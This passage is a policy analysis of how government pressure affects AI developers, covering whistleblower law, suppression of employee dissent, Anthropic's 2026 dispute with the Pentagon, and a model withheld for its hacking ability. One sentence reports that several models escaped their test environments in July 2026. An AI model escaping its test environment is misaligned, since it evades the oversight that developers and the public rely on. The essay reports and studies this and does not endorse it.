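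The two jobs can also overlap. If the White House asks about incidents, as the task force does, 5 of the 8 months spent on its request might also count towards the search that state law requires. The search would then get 9 of the 10 months it needs. If the White House asked about political slant instead, the search would get 4.

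## Suppression of internal dissent and whistleblowing

If a safety team puts a White House request ahead of a search required by state law, some of its members will probably think this is a mistake. These employees know what the company has neglected long before any regulator does. Whether outsiders find out depends partly on what happens to employees who object.

### Dissent, discipline and leaks

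Employees dissent internally when they object to an employer's decision within the company, for example by asking a manager to delay a launch. Dissent becomes whistleblowing when they report danger or wrongdoing to someone outside the normal chain of command. A company suppresses dissent when it punishes or threatens to punish people for it, or takes away their means of expressing it. A manager who listens to an objection, disagrees and launches the product anyway has overruled dissent but hasn't suppressed it.

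Companies also discipline dissenters for ordinary reasons, such as poor work or mistreating colleagues. Discipline is retaliation if the company would not have imposed it on someone with the same record who had never objected to anything, but outsiders can seldom determine this. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that almost no one can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that the uncertainty alone can deter colleagues from speaking up. Nothing in the public accounts connects the dismissal to the government.

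An employee who gives a competitor the method for training a model leaks a secret without warning anyone of a danger. But some warnings contain secrets, since proof that a model can break into a bank's network may include instructions for doing it. Whistleblower laws usually deal with this by protecting reports to particular recipients, such as a regulator, rather than public disclosure. The employee's protection therefore depends on who those recipients are and whom they answer to.

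### Russian employers and the 2011 election

A ruler can usually influence a company's employees through its managers. Officials can threaten the company's loans, contracts or licences, and the managers control employees' pay and jobs. The managers may act without an order if they can guess what the officials want.

In *Political Machines at Work*, Timothy Frye, Ora John Reuter and David Szakonyi studied this chain of pressure in Russia. They surveyed employers and, separately, workers to find out how often employers used the workplace to get employees to vote for the regime. The surveys took place around the parliamentary elections of December 2011, when Vladimir Putin was prime minister and preparing to return to the presidency. Just under one-quarter of employers had mobilised their employees politically in some way.

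Mobilisation was most common at firms the state could easily hurt. Some depended on the state for money. Others were in industries whose assets cannot be moved, so an owner who quarrelled with officials could not take the business elsewhere. Mobilisation was also more common where jobs were scarce, and employers were more likely to target workers who depended heavily on them.

These results are associations, and some managers may have campaigned for the ruling party because they liked it. But that doesn't easily explain why mobilisation was concentrated among firms and workers with the most to lose. Employers may have underreported behaviour that many people consider improper, in which case the true share was higher.

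In *Vote Brokers, Clientelist Appeals, and Voter Turnout*, Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi (2019) later used survey experiments in Russia and Venezuela, varying whether an appeal to vote came from a boss or a party activist. Voters consistently responded more strongly to the boss. The researchers attribute this to employers' control over jobs and access to employees' social networks at work. Respondents reacted to an imagined appeal, so the experiments don't measure how many people voted because their employer asked them to.

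American employers also discuss politics with their workers, although no personalist ruler forces them to. In a national survey in April 2015, Hertel-Fernandez found that 13 percent of employees reported contacts from their employer about specific issues or candidates, and 11 percent reported contacts only about registering and turning out to vote. About 5 percent of workers in his 2015 data said their employer had contacted them about politics in the previous two years. The Russian surveys are therefore more useful for the kinds of firms they identify than for the overall share.

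Employers may find it easier to keep workers quiet about a danger than to influence their votes, because ballots are secret while a public warning usually identifies the person who gave it. But AI researchers are in a much stronger position than workers in a Russian town with one large employer, since competing developers are eager to hire them. They depend on their current employer mainly for shares in the company, which can be worth far more than a salary and which they may not yet be free to sell.

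### Choosing loyal subordinates

Pressure on staff is less necessary if everyone in a senior post already wants to please the ruler. *Dictators and Their Viziers*, by the economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin, explains why insecure rulers might choose such people even when they are bad at their jobs. A senior adviser could join a plot against the ruler, and a competent adviser is more dangerous, as well as more useful, because he or she is better at judging which plots will succeed.

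A simplified version shows the mechanism. Suppose that an adviser who joins a plot gains G if it succeeds and loses L if it fails. If p is the chance of success, joining pays when

pG > (1 − p)L

If G and L are equal, the adviser joins only when the plot is more likely to succeed than to fail. Suppose plots fail without the adviser, and with the adviser's help, strong plotters succeed 90 percent of the time and weak ones 10 percent. The ruler is insecure, so 30 percent of plotters are strong.

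If 30 percent of plotters are strong, and a plot the adviser joins succeeds 90 percent of the time with strong plotters and 10 percent with weak ones, the average chance of success is 34 percent (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1). A mediocre adviser can't tell strong plotters from weak ones, so he stays loyal at those odds. A competent adviser recognises the strong plotters and joins them, and the ruler loses power in 27 percent of plots (0.3 × 0.9). For a secure ruler, who faces strong plotters only 2 percent of the time, a competent adviser poses a risk of just 1.8 percent, and good advice may well be worth that risk.

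An adviser's mediocrity stops protecting the ruler from betrayal if the ruler becomes weak enough. Once more than half of plotters are strong, even an adviser who can't tell strong plotters from weak ones does better by joining a plot.

*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) offers another reason for the same choice. Subordinates decide how much effort to put into keeping the ruler in power. Capable subordinates have less reason to be loyal because a successor may want to employ them if the ruler falls.

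Neither model transfers directly to a company. A chief executive can't usually overthrow a president, so the president risks much less by tolerating a capable one. The company's owners choose its managers and lose money if those managers are incompetent, so they would prefer someone who is both capable and acceptable to the ruler. Such people often exist. Tom Brown, who met the Commerce Secretary for Anthropic in June 2026 while Dario Amodei kept his distance, was more acceptable to the government, but nobody has suggested that he understood the company's models less well. The connected Chinese companies that Fisman and Wang studied are further evidence that political acceptability and competence can go together, since they earned more than others despite their higher rate of worker deaths.

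The logic applies better to a company that is hiding something. A good head of safety can tell which faults are serious and which ones a regulator would believe, and so knows when a report would succeed. An executive with a dangerous secret might prefer someone less perceptive, or might limit what the head of safety can see. Zakharov's argument also fits AI developers because their best researchers can easily find work elsewhere. A developer that appoints people mainly to please the president risks having competitors hire away the staff it most needs.

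No study shows AI developers choosing weaker safety managers for political reasons. In *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), Sonin himself called the theory a "toy model" that gives a rough idea of how things work but isn't suited to exact forecasts.

### Oleg Tinkov and his bank

Oleg Tinkov founded Tinkoff Bank, one of Russia's largest credit card issuers. On April 19, 2022, he condemned the invasion of Ukraine on Instagram as a "massacre". According to Tinkov, the next day the Kremlin told the bank's senior executives to cut ties with him. Nine days after the post, Interros, a company owned by the mining magnate Vladimir Potanin, announced that it was buying Tinkov's 35 percent stake in the bank's parent company. "It was like a hostage — you take what you are offered," Tinkov said afterwards (The Moscow Times, 2022).

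If Tinkov's account is right, officials pressured the bank's managers rather than Tinkov himself. The managers would then have had a reason to get rid of him to protect the bank, whatever they thought about the war.

The bank denied to the New York Times that anyone had threatened its leaders. It had immediately distanced itself from Tinkov, calling its largest shareholder "one of its clients" and wishing him a speedy recovery from leukaemia, bne IntelliNews reported. It then announced that it would drop his name because the brand had outgrown it. Interros said that Russia's central bank had approved the purchase. When the sale was announced, Tinkov did not complain of coercion and said he was proud of having built the best bank in the country, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Bank Founder Sells Group Stake After Ukraine Criticism* (2022), though he might have said the same under the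 pressure he later described.

Tinkov had also become a problem for the bank because Britain had sanctioned him in March, which could make any company he partly owned harder to do business with. The company's shares had already plummeted after the invasion, as Reuters' *Russian tycoon Tinkov sells stake in TCS Group to billionaire Potanin* (2022) noted. Tinkov puts his loss at nearly $9 billion, according to Lichtenberg (2025). If that figure is based on the stake's prewar value, part of the loss came from the invasion and the sanctions rather than from his post. Neither party disclosed the price at the time, so outsiders could not calculate how large a discount Potanin received.

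The speed of the sale makes political pressure likely, but the evidence for a direct threat comes mainly from Tinkov himself. He had a reason to emphasise his break with the Kremlin, because he wanted Britain to lift its sanctions on him. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) reported that Britain lifted them in July 2023 and that he has renounced his Russian citizenship.

Tinkov was a billionaire living abroad, so he could take risks in speaking out that an ordinary employee of his bank could not. The staff who stayed had just watched their managers disown the bank's founder over a social media post.

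### Contracts and internal channels at AI developers

AI developers suppressed internal dissent before any of them had reason to fear the president. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company, which put at risk nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, complaining that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns.

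OpenAI's motive was presumably commercial, since bad publicity can drive away customers and investors in any political system. But a contract written for commercial reasons also silences employees whose warnings would be politically inconvenient, so a company under pressure from a president would not need new methods to suppress such warnings.

Developers have since promised to make it easier for staff to raise concerns. OpenAI's published policy on raising concerns gives staff an anonymous hotline and recognises their right to report to government agencies. When the Future of Life Institute rated leading developers in July 2025, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. In its October 2024 safety framework, Anthropic gave staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the framework and promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns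 publicly. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to maintain an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who made a report, and inform directors and officers regularly.

The president learns nothing from an internal report unless the company passes it on. This makes it the safest kind of report for the employer, and it is often the quickest way to get a fault fixed. It works badly if the company's leaders already know about the fault and are keeping quiet to avoid trouble with the government. An anonymous channel also protects employees less when only three or four of them knew the fact in question.

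Outside evaluators could make internal dissent harder to suppress. METR's staff at Anthropic can see much of what employees see, so they may come across a concern that managers have dismissed. But they are there at the company's invitation, and an employee who talks to them may not have the legal protection of someone who reports to a regulator.

### Recipients outside the company

Employees who give up on internal channels have to consider how an outside recipient can help them and what the president can do with the information they disclose. The table compares the recipients available to employees of American developers.

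| Recipient | Does the president control the recipient? | What the executive branch could do to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Managers or the board | No, though they may try to anticipate what he wants | Nothing, unless the company passes the report on |
| California's attorney general | No; voters elect the attorney general | Little, unless the state shares or publishes the report |
| Federal agencies | Largely; he appoints their heads and can dismiss most of them | Restrict a product, cancel a contract or open an investigation |
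| Congress | No, though members of his party may fear him | Act on whatever members pass on or publish |
| The EU's AI Office | No | Little, unless the office shares or publishes the report |
| The press | No | Act on whatever journalists publish |

California's attorney general is the most independent American recipient of whistleblower reports with real enforcement powers. SB 53 protects employees who report to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with authority to address the problem. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The catastrophe must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

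SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who finds an alarming test result may not be covered. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticises late amendments that narrowed eligibility. California's general whistleblower law still covers other employees, but it protects reports of legal violations, and many dangerous things an AI model can do are not illegal.

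Congress could also remove some of the state protections. In December 2025, whistleblower groups led by the National Whistleblower Center (2025) urged lawmakers to reject any measure that overrode state AI laws, warning that it would remove critical protections for whistleblowers. A bipartisan House draft released in June 2026 would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A court might decide that a rule against dismissing whistleblowers concerns employment rather than model development, and therefore leave it in force, but employees could not count on that when deciding whether to risk their careers.

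Federal agencies have the most power to act on a warning and are the most exposed to the president's wishes. CAISSI, which now reports to the White House, has the technical staff to understand a warning about a model, but it can't protect the person who sends it. The Securities and Exchange Commission accepts reports about companies that mislead investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the accounting fraud at Enron, protects employees of publicly traded companies who report securities fraud or breaches of the commission's rules, as Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains. Staff at a publicly traded developer therefore have some protection, but they would have to present the danger as something the company had concealed from its shareholders. A danger the company had honestly disclosed would not qualify.

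A separate federal law protects employees of Pentagon contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Such a danger is much closer to what an AI safety researcher would want to report. The protection includes reports to Congress and to inspectors general, who investigate misconduct within agencies. Inspectors general are supposed to be independent of the leaders they investigate, but in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's.

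Federal employees, such as CAISI's testers, can take complaints of whistleblower retaliation to a different office, the Office of Special Counsel. To keep it independent, Congress allowed the president to dismiss its head only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct. In February 2025, Trump dismissed the special counsel, Hampton Dellinger, without giving any of these reasons. Dellinger sued and won in a district court, but an appeals court let the dismissal take effect while the case continued, and he dropped the lawsuit in March. Trump then filled the post temporarily with members of his cabinet.

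The office has no authority over how a private company treats its staff. Its loss of independence still matters to AI developers' employees because government testers may be the only other people who know about a dangerous result. A tester who believes that officials have softened a finding about a favoured company must now turn for protection to an office whose head the president can dismiss at will.

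The EU's AI Office, which is outside the president's reach, has an online tool for anonymously reporting suspected violations of the EU's AI Act. Since August 2, 2026, the EU's general whistleblower law has also prohibited retaliation against people who report such violations, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus*. The tool is useful to employees anywhere in the world because anonymity doesn't depend on a court, but someone in San Francisco could find it hard to enforce European employment rights against an American employer. Reports must also concern a breach of the AI Act rather than danger in general.

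Journalists don't answer to any government and can make a warning hard to ignore, as they did with OpenAI in 2024. But SB 53's special protection doesn't cover reports made to journalists. Officials can also read what is published, so an employee who goes to the press can't control who uses the information or for what purpose.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

A U.S. Senate bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, would fill the largest gap in federal law. Chuck Grassley, the Republican chair of the Judiciary Committee, introduced it in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. His office said at the time that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements were discouraging current and former employees from making disclosures to the federal government.

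The bill would protect employees who report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Protected reports would include those about security lapses, violations of federal law, and a company's failure to respond properly to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. An employee who suffered retaliation could win reinstatement and double back pay, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. Companies could not use arbitration clauses signed in advance to keep these disputes out of court.

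This standard matters because it doesn't require anyone to have broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an OpenAI employee who foresaw that a model might escape its test environment, as several models did in July 2026, and warned a government body. It is unclear whether existing law would protect that employee. The bill would give the employee a much better case, although the company could still argue that it had responded properly to the danger. The federal government has applied the same standard to its own employees for decades, and courts have not interpreted it as requiring a catastrophe.

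The employee would first complain to the Labor Department, whose head the president can dismiss. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, the employee could take the case to federal court. A politically motivated official could therefore delay a case but not stop it. Six months is still a long time to go without a salary, especially for someone who has also lost shares in the company.

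*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) concludes that the bill already meets most of the requirements for strong legislation. It proposes changes to the dangers and people the bill covers, the penalties, the remedies for retaliation, and the reporting channels. Three of its four authors also wrote the Tech Policy Press article that made the case for the bill, so the two assessments are not independent.

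The bill was still in committee in June 2026. That month, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment would also cover contractors, who do much of the testing of AI models. Senators from both parties support it, which makes it harder to present as an attack on the president or the industry.

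The whistleblower protections would restrain the employer but would not limit what officials could do to the company after reading a report. An employee at a company on bad terms with the president may worry about that as much as about losing their job.

### Reports that officials can use against the employer

Employees usually worry that their employer and the government will both ignore a warning. If the president wants to protect the company, a federal agency may not act on a complaint, and the employee would do better to go to California or EU authorities, or to a newspaper. But if the president is looking for a reason to punish the company, officials can use an accurate report of a modest fault as a respectable justification for a sanction they already wanted to impose.

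The export controls that followed Amazon's report about Fable in June 2026 show how much one finding can cost a developer. Amazon was another company rather than a whistleblower, and officials may have acted only out of concern for security. But an Anthropic employee who found a similar fault a month later would have known that reporting it to a federal agency might cost the company weeks of sales.

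Suppose such an employee values getting the fault fixed at 10 and a long ban on the company's products at −50. A report to a federal agency has an 80 percent chance of getting the fault fixed and a 20 percent chance of causing a ban. Its expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, so the employee keeps quiet or looks for another recipient. A report to the state has only a 40 percent chance of getting the fault fixed but no chance of causing a ban, so its expected value is 4. If the federal report had only a 5 percent chance of causing a ban, its expected value would be 5.5, and the employee would choose the federal agency, which is more likely to get the fault fixed.

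These numbers are invented, but the reasoning fits people who join a developer because they think it is more careful than its competitors. The more they believe this, the less they will want to damage the company, even if they think it has made a dangerous mistake. Unpredictable punishment therefore discourages conscientious employees, as well as ambitious ones, from reporting problems. It gives people who want revenge on the company a reason to report, so officials may hear from people with grudges while those with more balanced concerns stay away.

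Employers may also treat dissent differently if a report to the government could take their main product off the market. Ordinarily, they can regard an employee who wants to inform the government as a nuisance or a useful critic. Under this threat, managers have reason to share safety findings with only a few people and to question whether each can be trusted, which would leave fewer people able to notice a mistake. They might describe this as security, and sometimes they would be right, because developers do have to protect their models from theft.

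Politicians can use public statements in the same way as private reports. In his letter about Anthropic's share sale, Senator Moreno used general warnings from a former and a current researcher as evidence against the company. That gave every developer a commercial reason to want its researchers to say less.

An employee's report can also be the only check on a developer that is hiding a dangerous fault, even if that developer has refused a president's demand on principle. To reduce the risk that a president uses such reports against the company, Congress could have them sent to a body that can investigate and demand repairs but has no power over the company's contracts or export licences. An inspector general protected from dismissal would come closer to this than Commerce or the Pentagon does.

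### The 2026 letters over military use

In late February 2026, while the Pentagon was pressing Anthropic to drop its limits on military use, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*. It urged their leaders to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing people without human oversight. The letter argued that the government was trying to divide the companies by making each afraid that another would give in. Hundreds of employees signed it, and the organisers let them do so without publishing their names.

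The signatories opposed something the executive branch wanted, and their companies had military business to lose. They also had reason to know that activism could get employees fired. In 2024, Google dismissed about 50 people after protests against a contract with the Israeli government. Google said they had disrupted its offices, so it could describe the dismissals as ordinary discipline, but some of those dismissed said they had not taken part in the disruption.

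In March, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief in support of their employers' competitor Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon. OpenAI had by then reached its own agreement with the Pentagon, and its head of robotics hardware, Caitlin Kalinowski, resigned over how little the company had deliberated about surveillance and autonomous weapons.

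The letter and the brief show that political pressure on the companies had not silenced their staff, but not how many others wanted to sign and were afraid to. The organisers allowed anonymous signatures, which suggests they expected some employees to be afraid, though those employees may have feared their managers, the government or online abuse. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon shows that a company can tolerate dissent and still do what the dissenters oppose.

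Signing a letter about a public dispute is much safer than reporting a hidden fault. The signatories disclosed no confidential information, and a company that dismissed several hundred researchers would have badly damaged itself. If only one employee knows that a test result is missing from a system card, colleagues cannot join in reporting it until they learn about the result.

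## Withholding dangerous capabilities

When a developer withholds a capability because it could do harm, a personalist executive's reaction depends largely on who is denied it. The employees who signed the 2026 letters wanted their companies to refuse something to the government itself.

Developers usually withhold a capability from the public by giving a model only to selected customers or by disabling some of its functions. A developer can also withhold a capability from the executive by refusing to let government agencies use a model for some purpose. In an ordered withdrawal, the executive makes the developer take a model away from customers it wants to serve. The developer may think the model is safe, so obeying the order is not evidence of caution.

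Between late February and mid-June 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for two purposes, kept a new model from the public, and shut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after the export controls of June 12. The administration punished Anthropic for the refusal, but officials wanted it to be stricter about withholding the new model.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find and exploit software flaws without human help, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*. A criminal could use this skill to break into a hospital's network, but the maker of the hospital's software could also use it to find and fix the flaw first. To give defenders a head start, Anthropic offered the model through Project Glasswing to organisations that maintain widely used software or defend important networks, rather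 than sell it to everyone. The first partners included Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation.

Anthropic briefed senior officials from several agencies before anyone outside the company had Mythos, and later gave government bodies access. On April 17, Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. By early May, the National Security Agency was using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft products, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. (The columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) The agency is part of the Pentagon, which was defending in court its decision to label Anthropic a security risk.

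The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access from roughly 50 companies to 120. Officials cited security, but they also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve both these companies and the government. Anthropic denied that it did. The security argument was reasonable, because each additional company creates another place where someone could steal or misuse access. The worry about computing power suggests that officials also wanted to protect the government's own supply.

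There is no sign that the administration asked for the original restriction. Anthropic may also have had commercial reasons for it, since a company can run short of computing power for an expensive model, and a model too dangerous to sell attracts publicity. But the decision carried little political risk. It gave officials early use of a valuable model and a reason to talk to a company they had been trying to exclude.

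OpenAI made a similar choice on September 1. It announced that its Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cybersecurity capabilities, as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports. OpenAI was on better terms with the president than Anthropic was, so a developer can withhold capabilities from the public whether or not it is in favour.

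Anthropic's lead was brief. By early May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched Mythos's capabilities, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand*. By June, Anthropic itself was selling Fable 5 to the public.

### The uses Anthropic refused

Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon, recounts the dispute in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the terms for these agencies allowed much that Anthropic forbade ordinary customers, including offensive cyber operations. But the terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and kill targets without a human decision.

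Under these limits, Anthropic withheld permission for some uses but not the capability itself. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do and had no technical means of stopping a forbidden use, so it relied on the Pentagon to keep its word.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On autonomous weapons, Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task where a mistake could be so grave. That objection would weaken as models improved.

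He objected that surveillance law had not caught up with the technology. The government can lawfully buy records of people's movements and web browsing. For most of history it could not have employed enough analysts to assemble such records into a profile of every citizen, but an AI model could do it. A promise to obey the law would therefore not rule out the surveillance that worried Anthropic.

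The Pentagon mainly argued that the military, not a supplier, should decide how to fight within the law. Emil Michael, the undersecretary who led the negotiations, said that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if officials called in real time, which a commander in combat could hardly rely on. Thayer (2026) gives the best version of this argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He writes that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty for the people who depend on its product. Unlike Amodei, elected officials also answer to voters.

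Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. This is a good answer to the charge that the company was trying to control the military. A customer that dislikes a supplier's terms can normally go elsewhere, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that he had "many other vendors" who had never raised such concerns.

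### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth made that remark to Amodei at a meeting on February 24, where he also praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's contractors and other agencies. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply goods it needs for national defence. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to the military and the second that the military needed it.

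Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and similar agencies six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with the transition. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on March 3.

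The agencies obeyed quickly. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, suspended Anthropic's models the same day. State Department staff received instructions to cancel everything with the company "[p]er POTUS" (the president). The Securities and Exchange Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which are supposed to have some independence from the White House, also removed or prohibited Claude within days. Trump gave this order himself and agencies cited it, whereas his part in the June export controls is uncertain.

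The punishment was much larger than the business in dispute. Anthropic's main Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, while the company estimated that the full measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about being associated with it. Techdirt's *AI Bros Wanted Trump* (2026) calls the designation an attempt to destroy a company over a very modest limit. The article is fiercely critical, but the gap between the contract and the punishment supports part of its account.

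In a four-page memo justifying the designation, Michael claimed that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. He also complained that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Anthropic produced evidence that it cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government did not rebut that evidence.

### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

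OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Sam Altman said the agreement respected the same two limits. But OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" as the basic term and relied on existing law and policy to rule out the worst uses. It also kept technical controls, including running its models only in the cloud with its own safety systems. In early March, after criticism, OpenAI added wording that barred intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

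In the leaked memo for which he later apologised, Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safety layer was "safety theater". He had an obvious reason to disparage a competitor that was taking his customer, but the weakness he saw was real. A contract that permits every lawful use permits more if the executive adopts a broad reading of what surveillance law allows, while a specific prohibition stays the same.

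OpenAI's terms were weaker than Anthropic's, but OpenAI's systems might catch a forbidden request, while Anthropic had no way to detect a breach. The weaker terms may therefore restrain a customer more. Outsiders can't compare how well the two work, because the uses that matter most are classified.

The Pentagon was willing to accept some limits from OpenAI, which suggests that the limits alone did not cause the break with Anthropic. Officials may have objected to a supplier having the final word on what its terms meant, or to Anthropic arguing with them in public.

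### Anthropic's change to its own safety policy

On February 24, the day Amodei met Hegseth, Anthropic published the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it had first adopted in 2023. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if a model became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The new version dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. Instead, the company would delay development if its leaders both believed it was ahead of other developers and judged the risk of catastrophe significant. It also promised regular public risk reports and a published list of safety goals.

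Accounts of the cause differ. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that it made little sense for the company to bind itself while competitors pressed ahead. A person familiar with the matter told CNN that the change had nothing to do with the Pentagon. Critics doubted that a company under an ultimatum had weakened its best-known safety promise on the same day by coincidence.

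Competition is the better explanation. The Pentagon wanted permission for certain uses of existing models, and a promise to pause the development of future ones did not prevent those uses. Lin's history of the negotiations doesn't mention the policy. The change would also have been a strange concession, because Amodei refused the Pentagon's actual demand two days later. Rewriting such a document also takes longer than one meeting. The dispute may still have affected when Anthropic published the revised policy, or made its leaders less willing to accept another disadvantage, but no public evidence shows this.

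### Two courts and two answers

The Pentagon had used two procurement laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, one in San Francisco and one in the federal appeals court in Washington. In San Francisco, Lin temporarily blocked the measures before her on March 26. On April 8, the Washington court refused to suspend the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the military's needs in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk reported that, as a result, the Pentagon could keep Anthropic out of its contracts, but other agencies could keep using Claude. Defence contractors could also use it outside their Pentagon work.

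Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had punished it without giving it a chance to respond. Much of her reasoning concerns the timing of the government's actions. The Pentagon had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance while the disputed limits were in force, and nobody raised a supply-chain risk until the press reported the dispute. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings users cannot inspect, which left only its claim that it could not trust Anthropic.

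The ruling did not require the Pentagon to buy anything. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the government may reject a supplier's terms but may not use powers from outside the deal to punish the supplier for offering them.

The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on September 25, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). At a hearing in May, he had said that the model was unpredictable and might not work as the government wanted. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who later dissented, said at the same hearing that she saw no evidence of malice by the company and called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can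 Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

The judges disagreed partly about which dangers these laws cover. If a supply-chain risk means only the risk of deliberate sabotage, the case against Anthropic is weak. If it also includes the risk that a supplier's values will make its product behave in unwanted ways, the government has a better case, though the same reasoning could apply to any developer that trains a model to refuse harmful requests. The law before Lin concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the 2018 law before the Washington court refers to "any person". Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key points when Congress's record described a different kind of threat.

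On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November, and the Pentagon's own exclusion of Claude stands. Observers expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling in San Francisco.

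Executive branch officials have differed over Anthropic during the litigation. In early September, Michael reaffirmed the blacklist despite comments from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, concluded that the administration was not entirely aligned on the company. A developer's standing can therefore differ between departments even when the president has publicly condemned the company.

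The courts have so far only partly protected Anthropic, which kept its civilian government business, and that protection took a month to arrive. Another developer that refuses the Pentagon can expect to lose the Pentagon's business for at least many months, even if it eventually wins in court.

### Secrets shared with the executive

In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). The companies wrote that they had promptly told the US government and had consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not publicly name the affected algorithms, and they are keeping their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries secret.

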